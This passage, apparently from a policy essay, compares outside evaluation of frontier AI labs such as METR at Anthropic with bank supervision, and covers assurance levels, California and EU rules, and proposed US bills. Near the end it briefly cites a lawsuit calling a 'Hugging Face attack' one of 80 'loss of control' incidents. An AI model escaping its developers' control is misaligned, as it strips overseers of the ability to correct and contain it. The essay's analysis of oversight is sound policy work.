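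METR does have one power that bank examiners lack, which is that it can publish its concerns, apart from redactions. Reports on individual banks are confidential by law, so depositors usually don't find out when examiners are worried about a bank.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents and to miss what they don't have time to reach. In 2012 the main regulator of national banks had about 65 examiners inside JPMorgan Chase, which had some 260,000 employees, or one examiner for every 4,000 employees. By that crude measure, six people are plenty for Anthropic's human staff. But Anthropic's main platform also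 has about 5,000 agents for each of the six, and those agents run all night.

Outside checks can fail even when the checkers have large teams and legal powers. Bank examiners at JPMorgan did not stop a trading position that lost the bank about $6 billion in 2012. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. They had seen many of the problems, but nobody had made the bank act quickly enough. METR, an outside evaluator with no enforcement powers, is more exposed to this kind of failure, so Anthropic should at least promise a written reply to each METR finding by a fixed date.

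### Grades of assurance

"Independently assessed" can mean a weekend of testing or a year inside the company. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to show how much confidence to place in an audit. The levels range from an audit of a particular system over a limited time to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. At each higher level, the auditor takes less on trust. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

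The proposal covers a company's practices as well as its models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), published a year before the company's embedded assessments, described a narrower kind of outside assessment. It covered evaluations of models that confirm OpenAI's claims about capabilities and safeguards or add evidence for them. An assessor can confirm such a claim without learning whether the staff who made it ignored a warning.

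By this standard, the August investigation at OpenAI ranks near the bottom of the scale. It was short, and the company supplied the evidence, though tracing messages to their authors was a small step towards detecting deception. METR's position at Anthropic is stronger, because its staff can hear things that nobody intended to tell them. Neither is close to AAL-4, which would require an evaluator to be able to detect, for example, a training run that the company had left out of its records. That probably requires direct measurements of the computing clusters.

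A grade would also make weak audits easier to recognise. The accord specifies only an independent assessment, so an AAL-1 audit would satisfy it as well as an AAL-3 audit would.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI are the main legal rules affecting these companies' oversight. The code is a voluntary way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, which is binding.

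| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Security | The company publishes how it protects unreleased weights | The company sets a security goal that covers outside criminals, insiders and other expected attackers, and works to meet it |
| Internal use | Regular risk summaries to the state, filed privately | Risk assessment throughout development, for models sold in the EU |
| Outside assessment | The company publishes how it uses third parties | Independent evaluators for the most capable models, with exceptions |
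| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European rules require more, and a company with $10 billion in revenue could face a fine of up to $300 million, 300 times the Californian maximum for one violation. But the code lets a company skip outside evaluators if its new model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched and found nobody qualified. The rules also mostly don't cover a model that a company uses only in its American offices and never offers in Europe.

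SB 53 mainly holds a company to its own published framework. An earlier draft would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. The law does protect employees who report serious dangers, which matters more if assessors can speak only to approved staff.

A company can give the state less to enforce by wording its framework vaguely or by writing a second, thinner policy for compliance. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, cites Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, who notes that Anthropic was the first developer to write a separate and weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its fuller safety policy. He adds that the compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment.

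In early December 2026, Congress was considering three major AI proposals, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, and none is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, so a company could already be using a dangerous model internally while waiting for approval.

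The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to bank supervision. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

### Voluntary or compulsory

Supporters of voluntary oversight can point to its quick improvement. In August METR reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report by reading a company document, and by mid-October it had desks in Anthropic's building. A law drafted a year earlier would probably have required tests before release and left out companies' internal use of their models. As OpenAI says, standards for embedded evaluation don't exist yet, so a legislature that set them now would be guessing.

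Compulsory outside checks could also make companies less forthcoming. OpenAI gave METR more data than it had first offered because METR asked and OpenAI staff wanted to help. If a company's answers could lead to a fine, its lawyers would want to approve every answer. METR had this in mind when it worried about discouraging companies from inviting outside evaluators.

Government oversight isn't necessarily open, either. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies knows the details of the White House's voluntary framework for vetting frontier models before release. In a September letter to the president, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged him to publish the framework. A regulator that kept its findings secret would tell the public less than METR does.

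But voluntary terms can get worse as quickly as they improve. Within about two months, Altman's pledge of employee-like access had become access for a list of approved staff. OpenAI presented the November programme as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and the accord was vague enough for that to be true.

A company that lets evaluators publish its failures is also at a competitive disadvantage to a rival that admits no evaluators. The strongest argument for making outside evaluation compulsory for every company is that it would remove this disadvantage. A rule would also let someone other than the company choose the evaluator. At present, an evaluator that is too harsh risks losing its access under any of the arrangements above.

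The law can also let outsiders examine things that a company would rather exclude from review. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The court has not ruled on this claim. A state that sues can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, including about the weeks in May and June that METR could not examine. However, lawsuits come only after the harm and take years.

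The companies say they want some regulation. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines provision by provision. The problem is with the rules they propose. Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal bill contained some good provisions, but according to thezvi it would have overridden significant parts of state law. Calvin argues that it would also have made it extremely hard for the government to block a dangerous system. In a long reply to Calvin, Amodei pointed out that Anthropic had supported SB 53 and delayed Mythos.

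A sensible law would leave the methods to the evaluators, because those are still changing, and set requirements for what companies have an interest in weakening: the right to enter, the choice of evaluator, private access to staff, publication, and a deadline for responding to findings. The SAFE AI Act would provide at least the right to enter, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the first government evaluators might arrive in mid-2028, by which time OpenAI expects to have automated AI researchers. Until then, the only outsiders with inside access will be those the companies invite.
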